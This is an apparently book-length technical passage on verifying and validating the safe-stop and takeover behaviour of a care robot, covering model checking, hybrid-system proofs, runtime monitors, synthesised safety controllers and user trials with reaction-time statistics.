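A database of rules determines the Care-O-bot's behaviours, such as answering the doorbell or reminding somebody to take medicine. Each behaviour has a priority from 0 to 90 and a flag that marks it as interruptible or not. The robot performs one behaviour at a time, choosing the one with the highest priority among those whose conditions hold. An interruptible behaviour ends when the conditions of a higher-priority behaviour become true. Any other behaviour runs to completion.

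Dixon and colleagues translated the rules by hand into the input language of NuSMV, an open-source model checker. The model had 130,593 reachable states, and NuSMV needed between 6 and 12 seconds for each of seven properties on an ordinary PC. Three properties held and four failed, all as the researchers had expected. One of the failures was:

□(kitchen chosen → ◇ robot in kitchen)

A person who sends the robot to the kitchen from its screen therefore can't be sure it will get there. Going to the kitchen has priority 40, while the alert for an open fridge door has priority 60 and the doorbell's priority is higher still.

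The same scheme would be a bad way to implement a stop command. "Wait here" also has priority 40 and is interruptible, so if somebody left the fridge open, the robot could presumably leave a person who had asked it to wait. Giving "stop" a priority of 100 wouldn't solve the problem, because the fridge alert is not interruptible and the robot would first drive to the living room and make its announcement. The third formula fails on such a design. The stop has to bypass the list of behaviours, as a wired stop button does.

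The study also shows how much a proof depends on the model of the surroundings. In an earlier model of the same robot, a person could do one of six things at a time and the doorbell never rang. The new model included priorities and let the sensors change at any moment, and the researchers couldn't prove any of the earlier model's verified properties in it. Anyone who had relied on the first proofs would have expected the robot to obey an order that it might drop.

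To keep the new model small, they left out many delays of a minute or less, so they couldn't have used it to test a deadline of 3.5 seconds. They note that a larger model could include finer timing. Most of the effort probably went into the translation, which they describe as time-consuming and potentially error-prone. They wanted to automate it, and the bibliography of *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists a later paper, "CRutoN", on the automatic verification of a robotic assistant's behaviours.

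### Proving that a robot stops in time

A list of discrete states describes a robot rolling towards a rug only crudely. Mitsch and colleagues instead modelled the robot as a hybrid system, which combines a controller's separate decisions with the continuous motion that follows from them, and used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for such systems. In their models, the robot may take any curve within its limits, and a moving obstacle may go in any direction up to a maximum speed, so each theorem covers a family of controllers.

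The simplest theorem is about static safety, which means that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle. The robot may accelerate only if its distance to the nearest obstacle is greater than

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking power, A its greatest acceleration and ε the longest time between two decisions. The first term is the ordinary stopping distance. The second is the extra distance the robot needs if it accelerates fully until its next decision and then brakes. For the care robot, with v, A and b all at 0.5 and ten decisions a second, the formula gives 0.36 metres, the same distance at which its monitor has to switch to the fallback controller.

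Because people move, the researchers distinguish two further properties. Under passive safety, the robot is always at rest before anything can touch it. The required distance grows by how far the person can move while the robot is stopping, V(ε + (v + Aε)/b), where V is the person's top speed. Under passive-friendly safety, the robot also leaves the person enough room to stop. This adds V²/(2b₀) + τV, where b₀ is how hard the person can brake and τ is how long they take to react.

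Suppose that somebody walks towards the care robot at 1 metre per second, reacts within 1 second and slows down at 2 metres per second squared:

| Property | Guarantee | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | The robot never hits a stationary obstacle | 0.36 metres |
| Passive safety | The robot is at rest before the person reaches it | About 1.6 metres |
| Passive-friendly safety | The person also has room to stop | About 2.8 metres |

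A robot that halts in a dark hallway just in front of somebody hurrying to the bathroom is passively safe, even if the person falls over it. Passive-friendly safety is much closer to a safe state, which includes the surroundings. But it still assumes that the person sees the robot and tries to stop. If they don't, the robot counts as safe and the person as responsible, which makes little sense if the person has poor eyesight. Someone who takes 2 seconds to react needs 3.8 metres to stop, and many hallways are shorter than that.

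Neither property can cover the person holding the handle, because both require a positive distance between the moving robot and any person, and the distance to the user is zero for the whole trip. The designer has to treat the user as part of the robot's load and prove a different property for them, such as that the robot never brakes harder than 0.5 metres per second squared.

The formulas are also useful for setting speed limits. Mitsch and colleagues calculated that a robot with the care robot's acceleration and braking, making 40 decisions a second, can pass through a door with 25 centimetres to the nearest edge at up to 0.47 metres per second, so the care robot's usual 0.5 is slightly too fast. A robot that never moves satisfies all the safety properties, so they also proved that a robot following their rules can still reach a destination and cross an intersection.

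### Software that derives the safety rules

Engineers can use software to derive monitor rules that pass verification, instead of writing the rules first and checking them afterwards. Machin and colleagues developed SMOF, a safety monitoring framework cited in *Risk Structures* (2019), to do this. The engineer specifies a condition that must never occur, the quantities the monitor can measure and the actions it can take. The software then looks for rules that make the monitor act while there is still a margin before that condition occurs.

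For the care robot, the forbidden condition might be moving faster than 0.6 metres per second while somebody is leaning on the handle. A rule to brake gently above 0.5 metres per second prevents this, but so does a rule to keep the brakes on permanently. A search with safety as its only requirement could return either rule, so it also needs a requirement that the robot can still do its work.

In *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020) derive complete safety controllers for manufacturing cells that people and robots share, starting from the manufacturing process, a risk analysis and the regulations. Their software generates possible controllers, verifies them against correctness criteria and selects the best by criteria that engineers may set. The resulting controller can detect a hazard, move the process into a safe state and, in some circumstances,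 return it to a point where it can resume its task. An automatic return makes sense when a worker has stepped into the cell and out again, but after a human stop command it would violate the second formula, which requires a reset.

The verification uses probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely an outcome is instead of answering only yes or no. This suits risk assessment well, but the result depends on the probabilities assumed in the model. If the model assumes that workers enter the cell once an hour but they actually enter ten times an hour, the calculated risk may be far too low. Gleirscher and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems*, therefore make such guarantees conditional on probability assumptions that err on the safe side.

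They also address mistakes that can arise when a tool generates code from the chosen, verified design, because the design and the code use different formalisms and tools. They propose complete testing, in which a finite set of tests would expose any deviation from the design, as long as certain assumptions about the code hold. They present this as work in progress, so the care robot's maker would still need conventional tests of the finished controller.

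### Robots with learned controllers

A learned controller can be too large for any of these searches. The number of possible colour pictures of 640 by 480 pixels is 256 to the power of 921,600, which has more than 2 million digits. A controller that steers by camera could in principle respond differently to each picture.

As in the Simplex design, engineers can instead verify a smaller component between the learned controller and the motors. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots for hazardous environments, calls this component a "governor" and advises against connecting a learned classifier directly to the motors. In one of Mitsch and colleagues' models, the robot may choose any acceleration within its limits if the distance test allows it, and otherwise must brake. The theorem still applies if a neural network chooses the acceleration.

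Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022), in *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, tested a similar arrangement on a simulated car that learned to cross an intersection. A rule-based controller took over whenever the learned one didn't meet the safety constraint, and it was also part of the training. The simulated car met its requirements for safety, efficiency and comfort, but a simulation provides little evidence of how well the rules would work with dirty sensors.

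More recently, *Safe-ROS* (2025) described an architecture in which a formally verified safety function watches a robot and intervenes when needed, even if the rest of the robot's software is unverified or probabilistic. The demonstration supports the idea, but the verified property covers only basic safety behaviour. *Safe-ROS* acknowledges that it has no proof about the whole system, and that a full safety argument would have to define the safe states, recovery procedures and fault tolerance. These omissions are serious for the care robot, because a supervisor that always triggers the exit routines at the right moment is of little use if those routines make the robot drop the tea.

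*Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (2026) deals with systems whose rules change over time. In its example about driving, software breaks safety goals into subgoals, turns these into rules, and adds only verified rules to the set that governs the car. This guards against an update that contradicts the existing principles, but it can't catch a principle that somebody encoded wrongly at the start.

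A governor also needs information about the robot's surroundings. If a neural network is its only source of information about the rug, the governor will act on the network's mistakes. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) argues that state estimates from deep learning can't be trusted for safety-critical decisions, and it reviews monitors designed to detect errors in them. Simple sensors are enough for the care robot to stop safely after a command. But a distance sensor may well miss the turned-up edge of a rug, and then the only component that can recognise the hazard is a neural network that nobody has been able to verify.

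Some robots keep learning after delivery, so the robot in the home may no longer match the one the engineers checked. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* distinguishes learning about the environment, learning to perform better and learning new strategies. The guide recommends that designers and operators be able to identify such changes in each individual robot. The proofs probably still hold if the robot only updates its map of the furniture. But a new strategy for carrying cups could add a phase that the 24 joint states don't include, so the maker should repeat the check before the robot uses that strategy. The check takes only 12 seconds per property, so computing time is not a good reason to skip it.

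### What a runtime monitor adds

Every proof about a robot has the form "if these assumptions hold, the robot is safe". Engineers can't prove the assumptions in advance, but a runtime monitor can check many of them while the robot is working. Mitsch and colleagues describe how to turn their proofs into such monitors, which compare the real robot's behaviour with the model used in the proof.

The proof assumes that the care robot brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared. If the hallway is damp and the monitor measures only 0.3, the proof no longer applies at full speed. To stop within the same 0.25 metres, the robot has to slow to √(2 × 0.3 × 0.25), or about 0.39 metres per second. The monitor can impose that limit immediately, but it can detect the weaker braking only when the robot brakes, which may be too late. Having the robot brake briefly at the start of each trip would help.

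Other assumptions involve probabilities. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) concerns a robot that helps people put on clothes, a task with even closer contact than walking. One of the tools it cites, PARAM, can analyse models in which some probabilities are still unknown. Engineers can work out a formula in advance and let the robot insert measured values later. For instance, if the care robot recognises a spoken "stop" with probability p, it catches at least one of two independent calls with probability

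1 − (1 − p)².

To reach 99%, p has to be at least 0.9. If a loud television lowers p to 0.7, the result falls to 91%, and the robot should slow down or remind people of the button. The true figure is probably lower, because two calls in the same noise are hardly independent.

Monitors also collect evidence for the maker. If a fleet of care robots logs 1,000 stop commands without a failure, the maker can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, provided the conditions stay similar. To be as confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 stops without a failure. With ten stops a day in each of 100 homes, that would take 300 days. A proof deals with faults in the logic much faster, so the maker can use the logs for problems a proof can't cover, such as worn brakes.

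The separate "ethical verification system" in BS 8611 is a runtime monitor that assesses the robot's actions by their ethical outcomes. One rule for the care robot might be

□(bathroom occupied → ¬camera on),

where ¬ means "not". The guide also considers several such systems in parallel, for instance one for privacy and one for environmental issues, and recognises that somebody then has to manage the conflicts between them.

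Monitors can easily conflict. For example, the privacy monitor switches off the camera in the bathroom, but the safety monitor doesn't let the robot move without a picture. With *SOTER on ROS* (2020), a framework for adding monitors to robots, engineers had to combine the decisions of several monitors by hand. A reasonable rule for the care robot is that any monitor may make it more cautious, but none may block a stop command or shorten an exit routine. Under this rule, the robot would stand still and keep the handle rigid while the camera is off. A designer can check such a rule in the same way as the tasks. Ten monitors with two possible outputs each have 1,024 combinations, which a model checker can easily cover.

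An ethical monitor can enforce only what someone has specified. A rule about a camera is easy to write, but it is much harder to write one for detecting when a person feels humiliated by a robot that keeps asking whether she needs the toilet.

### Where the proofs stop

The model may not match the machine or the people around it. In the model's 24 joint states, an arm handing over a cup always gets it onto the tray within 3 seconds, but a real user might keep hold of the cup. The model has no state for this, so searching it won't reveal the problem, just as searching the first Care-O-bot model couldn't reveal what happens when the doorbell rings. Engineers can respond by leaving people's behaviour as free as possible in the model, testing the finished code and monitoring whether the assumptions hold. The 2021 white paper also recommends linking proofs with simulations and physical tests.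 These measures work well for assumptions that somebody knows they have made, but an unnoticed one will most likely surface in a trial with real people, or in use.

Sensors can also give wrong readings. Suppose the care robot relaxes its handle once the load sensor reads zero, and the sensor fails while a person is leaning on the handle. The designer can find this fault by adding a variable to the model for whether the sensor is right, which doubles the number of joint states to 48. The fix is to keep the handle rigid until a reset, whatever the sensor reads. For measurements that are only slightly off, Mitsch and colleagues proved versions of their theorems that allow bounded errors. If the care robot's brakes may deliver only 80% of their nominal power, its static safety distance rises from 0.36 to 0.43 metres, and a further position error of 5 centimetres raises it to 0.48 metres. These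 results hold only while the errors stay within the bounds, and a dirty camera lens may cause larger ones.

Verification is weakest when the specification names the wrong safe state. Cruise's engineers intended their car to pull over after certain collisions. A correct proof that it always did so would not have helped the woman under the car. BS 8611 pairs software verification with expert guidance, and experts can catch some of these errors if they see concrete runs instead of formulas. The designer can use a model checker to generate a run that ends with the robot "safe" and somebody still leaning on the handle, then show it to a physiotherapist, who may point out that the person has nowhere to sit. Tracing each requirement through to the finished system, as the white paper advises, also helps because it lets a reviewer find out why a rule exists. But experts have blind spots, and a physiotherapist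 reading a printout can only guess whether a particular user will stay calm when the handle stops moving.

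## Testing stop and takeover with users

The care robot's maker can find out whether somebody will stay calm when the handle stops moving only by letting people use the robot. Unlike a software inspection, a user trial can show whether people find the stop, recognise when they need it, act in time, understand what the robot does next, and accept its refusals.

People can fail at any of these even when the robot works correctly. After "stop", for example, the arm keeps moving for 3 seconds to put the tea on its tray. A user who expects everything to freeze may think the robot has ignored them, grab the arm and spill the tea.

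People also find it hard to predict a robot's own protective stops. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which professional dancers improvised with robot arms. An arm froze whenever a dancer pushed it past a preset limit, such as its maximum speed. The dancers asked the team's robot specialist about the limits and wiggled the arm to feel for them, but neither approach fully worked, so they moved more slowly. Frail users with only an instruction leaflet are unlikely to predict the stops any better.

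### Setting up the trial

IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering for medical devices, is a good model even if the care robot isn't legally a medical device. The manufacturer describes the intended users and lists the situations in which a mistake could cause harm. It improves the design through early tests, then evaluates the finished version with representative users according to a written plan. If somebody makes a harmful mistake, such as pressing the wrong button, the manufacturer looks for its cause in the design.

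Tests of the care robot need four groups of participants: people who will lean on it, carers, relatives who will connect remotely, and visitors. The first group should include people with an unsteady gait, arthritis, poor sight or slurred speech. Visitors should get no instructions, because real visitors won't get any. Frail participants need a harness, a physiotherapist within arm's reach, and lukewarm water instead of tea. All participants consent beforehand to tests in which the robot may misbehave, without being told when or how.

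Participants then do ordinary things, such as taking a drink to the living room. On a few trips, the staff trigger a fault, such as making the robot head for a strip of foam that looks like a turned-up rug or drift towards the wall. On other trips, the robot does something odd but harmless, such as taking a detour, so that the trial can also reveal needless stops. Each person's first surprise is the most informative, because after it they will half expect another.

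Two studies of drivers taking over from automated cars differ in how predictable they made the takeover request. In the simulator experiment in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), people did a memory task while the car drove at 100 km/h, and the request came at a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation started. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), the experimenter told people to start a side task about 60 seconds before each request, and a countdown showed the 4, 8 or 12 seconds they had left. A countdown is fine for comparing warning times, but a test of how people respond to a surprise fault shouldn't include one.

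The same study excluded five of its 42 participants, one of them for doing the task incorrectly. In a validation trial, that person's result could be the most important one, so the plan should count such results as failures unless the equipment broke.

The plan should also fix the pass criteria before anyone takes part. These are possible criteria for the care robot:

| Measure | What to record | Pass criterion |
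|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | Time from when the hazard becomes visible to the stop command | At most 2.5 seconds |
| Missed stops | Faults that nobody stops in time | None |
| Wrong stops | Stops when nothing was wrong | At most one in ten uneventful trips |
| Harm after stopping | Falls, stumbles, spills and distress | No falls, and no spills on anybody |
| Understanding | What people expect the robot to do next, and whether they reach for the arm | Nobody reaches into the arm's path |
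| Refusals | What people do when the robot declines an order | Nobody drags the robot away from a person leaning on it |

The 2.5-second limit comes from the design. If people can see the rug from 1.5 metres away and the robot moves at 0.5 metres per second and needs 0.25 metres to brake, they have (1.5 − 0.25)/0.5 = 2.5 seconds. A team that sets the limit only after measuring 3.1 seconds will easily find reasons to accept 3.5.

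Tests should ask users about distress separately, because people may perform well while they are afraid. In *Effects of Robot Arm Design and Movement Speed During Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), 56 people worked with a robot arm in virtual reality. Their surprise and fear rose with the arm's speed, and speed affected what they reported more than how they behaved or performed.

### How many people are enough

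If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that it appears at least once among n participants is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a problem affects 10% of users, the probability that at least one person in a trial of 15 encounters it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. Fifteen people per user group is a common minimum in tests of medical devices, and it works reasonably well for frequent problems. But the probability falls to 54% for a problem that affects 5% of users, and to 14% for one that affects 1%.

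A trial without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. After 60 independent successes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate p is the solution of (1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, or about 4.9%. In a home where a turned-up rug makes a stop necessary once a week, a 5% failure rate would mean about 2.6 missed stops a year.

The 60 successes may also be weaker evidence than they seem. If they come from 15 people in each of the four groups, each group alone could still have a failure rate of up to 18%. Repeating the test with the same people doesn't solve this. Suppose one user in ten can't press the button at all, and 15 people each try four times. There is a 21% chance that none of the 15 has this problem, and then all 60 attempts may succeed. With 60 independent attempts at the same 10% failure rate, the chance of no failures would be only 0.2%.

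For rare, severe failures, trials are even less practical than logs of stop commands. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 trials. At 20 minutes each, they would take 10,000 hours, and much of that time would involve exposing frail people to deliberate faults.

The maker can estimate the risk better by measuring separately how often people need to stop the robot and how often they fail to do so. Logs from homes give the first rate, and a trial with surprise faults gives an estimate of the second. If people need to stop the robot on one trip in 1,000 and fail up to 5% of the time, they fail on at most one trip in 20,000. Even that may be too often if a failure could kill somebody. The robot then has to stay safe when nobody presses anything, for instance by approaching rugs slowly enough that catching one doesn't tip it over. If a severe injury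 nearly happens during the trial, the maker should change the design even if the statistics are good.

### How quickly people press a stop button

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987) report some of the most direct measurements in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*. They asked nine men to hit an emergency button whenever a robot arm moved past its usual target, which it did in three of the 20 to 30 movements in each trial. At 15 centimetres per second, the men reacted in about 0.4 seconds and the arm overran by 6 centimetres. At 45 centimetres per second, they reacted in 0.25 seconds and it overran by 10.9 centimetres. Tripling the speed less than doubled the overrun because the men noticed the faster movement sooner, but the slower speed was still safer.

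They also cite an earlier experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues, in which people pressed a button to make a robot rise and it moved towards them instead. People took 0.53 seconds on average to stop it, and a person two standard deviations slower than average would take 1.42 seconds. In that time the care robot travels 71 centimetres, and braking brings its stopping distance to almost a metre. For the average person, the stopping distance is about half a metre, so a designer who plans for the average will leave slower people too little room.

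The position of the button matters less, at least for people who know where it is. In *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, Collins (1989) had 12 men aged 21 to 30 press stop buttons of two sizes in ten positions on a handheld control. The fastest average was 0.110 seconds, for a large button on the front, and the slowest was 0.169 seconds, for a small one on the left side. The care robot would travel 3 centimetres in the extra time. But timing started only when the hand began to move, and each man had practised 20 stops beforehand. The results therefore don't show how long it takes to find the stop, which was the problem for the restaurant staff in Cupertino, who were looking for it in an app while they held on to the robot.

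Helander and colleagues sort what an operator can do into four outcomes: stopping a dangerous movement, missing one, stopping a safe movement, and rightly leaving a safe one alone. They use signal detection theory to model the choice. In its standard form, an ideal operator presses the button when the evidence favours danger by more than a ratio of

β = g × (1 − p)/p,

where p is the share of movements that are dangerous, and g is how much is at stake in decisions about safe movements compared with dangerous ones. With three dangerous movements in 25, β is 7.3g. With one in 1,000, it is 999g, so the operator should wait for much stronger evidence. Real people adjust less than this, according to Helander and colleagues. Still, somebody who has just seen three faults in half an hour will probably press sooner than a user whose robot has behaved well for six months. Results from a trial are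 therefore likely to be optimistic.

The consequences of a stop matter too. Helander and colleagues warn that operators may miss dangerous movements if they expect a high penalty for restarting, for instance because of pressure to keep a production line moving. A user who has to wait ten minutes for the carer after every stop will hesitate in the same way. Participants should therefore go through the real restart, including the wait.

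### Knowing when to take control

A user can't watch the robot closely all day, so it would help to know which moments matter. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state s critical if the best action is much better than a random one:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t.

Q(s, a) is the robot's learned estimate of how well things will go if it takes action a in state s, and the designer chooses the threshold t. For the care robot, a door sill with somebody leaning on the handle is critical, unlike an empty hallway.

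In the main study, 60 online participants learned about two programs that steered a simulated car. The programs crashed about equally often, but one had trained for less time and failed in a few simple situations. One group saw ten critical states for each program, another watched a minute of driving, and a third saw random states. All participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in a set of pictured situations. Only the group that had seen critical states gave significantly higher ratings for the worse program than for the better one (p = 0.001). That group was also more willing overall to leave both programs in control.

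In an earlier study with 72 people and the video game Pong, almost half of those who had seen a program handle critical moments correctly would still have taken over unnecessarily. Nobody in either study had to stop a moving robot, so it is uncertain whether the benefit would hold for a robot in a hallway. The maker could easily test this by showing half the participants a few critical moments beforehand and comparing their missed and wrong stops with those of the other half.

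People seem to rely on a more obvious cue. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports that eight people with experience of remote control, who supervised simulated robots in training, tended to step in as the robot stalled. This is worrying for the care robot, because a robot that rolls steadily towards a rug doesn't stall. The participants' corrections were also unreliable. The study estimates that the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant and task. A takeover is therefore not a safe state in itself, and the trial has to record what people do with the controls after taking over.

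Experience affects when people step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people identical recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others, who gave the robot more time to free itself. The size of the effect is uncertain because the most experienced group had only five people. Stepping in early is safer if a stop causes little harm or disruption. A carer who has used the robot for a year may wait longer than on the first day, so the maker should repeat the trial with experienced users.

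*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, found that mean takeover times in cars ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. Drivers took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were doing demanding side tasks. A driver is already sitting at the controls, so 2.72 seconds would probably be too low an estimate for a relative who has to find her phone before she can take over a robot.

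The robot can also ask for help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot to ask only when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to improve matters. In simulation and with a physical robot, it explored more efficiently and sent fewer unnecessary alerts. It also supported novices better without holding experts back. The researchers measured help during training by how much new area the robot explored afterwards. A care robot would need another measure, such as whether the user got safely to a chair, and it still couldn't ask for help with a hazard it hadn't detected, such as a rug.

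### Checking one handover in three ways

Formal proof, simulation and user trials each miss some problems, so it makes sense to compare their results. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) does so for BERT 2, a humanoid upper body that hands parts to a person. The robot should let go only if its sensors show that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The researchers wanted at least 95% of handovers to succeed for use in a factory, or 60% for research.

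A probabilistic model checker first calculated a success rate of almost 100%. The model assumed that each sensor was right 95% of the time and that the robot kept checking until all three agreed. In 100 simulations with the robot's real control code, only 80 succeeded, because the object sometimes slipped out of the robot's hand, which nobody had thought to include in the formal model.

The two methods now disagreed, and neither matched a test on the real robot, which dropped the object in 3 of 100 attempts. That was more often than the model assumed and much less often than in the simulation. Ten volunteers then did ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The robot lost its grip in two of the failures, the pressure sensor didn't register a gentle pull in seven, and the tracking system lost the object in three.

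Webster and colleagues used these findings to correct the simulator. They gave the objects more realistic physical properties, made the tracking fail occasionally, and let the simulated person pull with as little as 1 newton instead of 5. In 500 new runs, 87.8% succeeded. One run crashed because the control code couldn't reach the motion planner and didn't handle the error. If this crash happens once in 500 handovers, there is an 82% chance that it won't occur in a trial of 100.

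The formal model still gave almost 100% after the researchers entered the measured sensor error rates. They had measured errors per handover, but the model applied them to each reading and let the robot retry repeatedly. When they corrected the model to use one reading per handover, the result fell to 90.0%. Adding the grip failures lowered it to 88.2%, and adding the crash lowered it to 88.0%, which was good enough for research but not for the factory.

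The other safety requirements show how differently the methods fail:

| Method | What it contributed | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | In every run of the model, the robot kept hold of the object if the person wasn't ready | Dropped objects, until the researchers added them; speeds and distances |
| Simulation | Dropped objects and the rare crash | Close encounters, since the person and robot never came within 10 centimetres of each other |
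| Trial with people | Gentle pulls; real rates of dropping and tracking errors | The crash; what happens if the person isn't ready |

The robot sometimes started too fast, both in simulation and in the trial with people. It broke its speed limit in 63 of 500 simulations and in 20 of the 98 trial handovers that had a result.

The three methods agreed closely at the end (88.0%, 87.8% and 88.0%) partly because the researchers had tuned two of them with data from the third. The agreement still shows that they had found the main causes of failure, which the trial alone would have shown less clearly. It is weak evidence about other users, because eight of the ten volunteers worked or studied in robotics and all of them practised until they had succeeded three times in a row. One volunteer accounted for four of the 12 failures. Everybody had instructions to cooperate, so the trial never tested whether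 the robot keeps hold of an object when the person isn't ready for it, which may be the most important question for a robot that hands over hot tea.

The care robot's maker could use the same approach for the stop. If a participant keeps hold of the cup while the arm is lowering it, the maker can add this to the model, search the joint states again, and check whether the robot still reaches its safe state within 3.5 seconds. If it doesn't, the maker should change the exit routine and test the new one in the next trial with people who won't let go.

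### Looking for hazards with users

A trial tests only the situations that somebody has put into the plan. Future users can help to find others. Menon, Rainer and colleagues, in *X-HAZOP*, adapted a method from safety engineering in which a group goes through a list of guide words and asks "what if?" about each function of a machine. In one type of workshop, writers improve stories and descriptions so that people without technical knowledge can understand them. In the other, participants use texts of this kind to look for ethical hazards. Nobody in the workshops examined a stop function, but the guide words suit one well:

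| Guide word | Question about the stop | Possible hazard |
|---|---|---|
| More | What if it stops more than the user expects? | The handle locks and the user feels trapped |
| Late | What if it stops later than the user expects? | The user lets go and falls |
| Opposite | What if it seems to do the opposite? | The arm moves after "stop" and the user panics |
| In addition | What if it also does something else? | It calls the carer, and the user is too embarrassed to press it again |
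| Never | What if it doesn't stop? | The user stops trusting the button |

Five writers took part in each of two writing workshops. Five researchers and 13 pupils aged 13 to 17 looked for hazards in robots that remind people to take medicine, offer video calls and suggest exercises. They found three hazards that BS 8611 doesn't list. One was "erosion of confidence", in which a robot that keeps suggesting company makes people doubt their own feelings. Of the pupils who answered the question, 75% thought they would have missed at least one hazard without the method. The pupils noticed before the researchers did that the robot's advice might not fit every culture, which supports inviting different groups.

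Menon and colleagues call the results a proof of concept because the groups were small and short of time. The five researchers also seem to have developed the method themselves, judging by *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024), which describes a workshop with the same robot in the same house. No group consisted of frail or older people, the most likely users of a care robot. The method is still worth using because it takes only an afternoon, but the care robot's maker should run it with people who need a handle to walk.

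### When users disagree

BS 8611 warns that validation may give different results with different users. Suppose the robot announces "I can't move, she's holding on" when it refuses an order. Nine users may find this reassuring, while the tenth feels humiliated in front of her guests. An average rating of 4.6 out of 5 wouldn't reveal that she has stopped using the robot. The maker should therefore report results for each group and look into every strong objection. Some disagreements are easy to solve, for example with a quieter voice. Braking is harder, because a rate that feels sluggish to one person may knock another off balance. The robot then needs a setting for each user, or one that is safe for the least steady user.

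A perceived hazard can also be a harm in itself. *EHAZOP* cites BS 8611's example of bias, which can harm people who believe they are experiencing it even if the robot treats everyone equally. By the same reasoning, a technically perfect stop that terrifies a user has harmed her, and the maker can't dismiss her reaction as a misunderstanding.

Expert guidance is most useful where users can't judge the risk or the trial can't safely create it. A participant may be happy with an abrupt stop because the harness held her up, while a physiotherapist watching the video can tell that she would otherwise have fallen. Two physiotherapists who rate the videos separately, without knowing which version of the robot they are watching, give better evidence than one who helped to design it. Experts can also set limits that users' preferences should not change, such as how hard the robot may brake. They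 are much less useful for judging whether the robot frightens a user, because she knows that better than they do.
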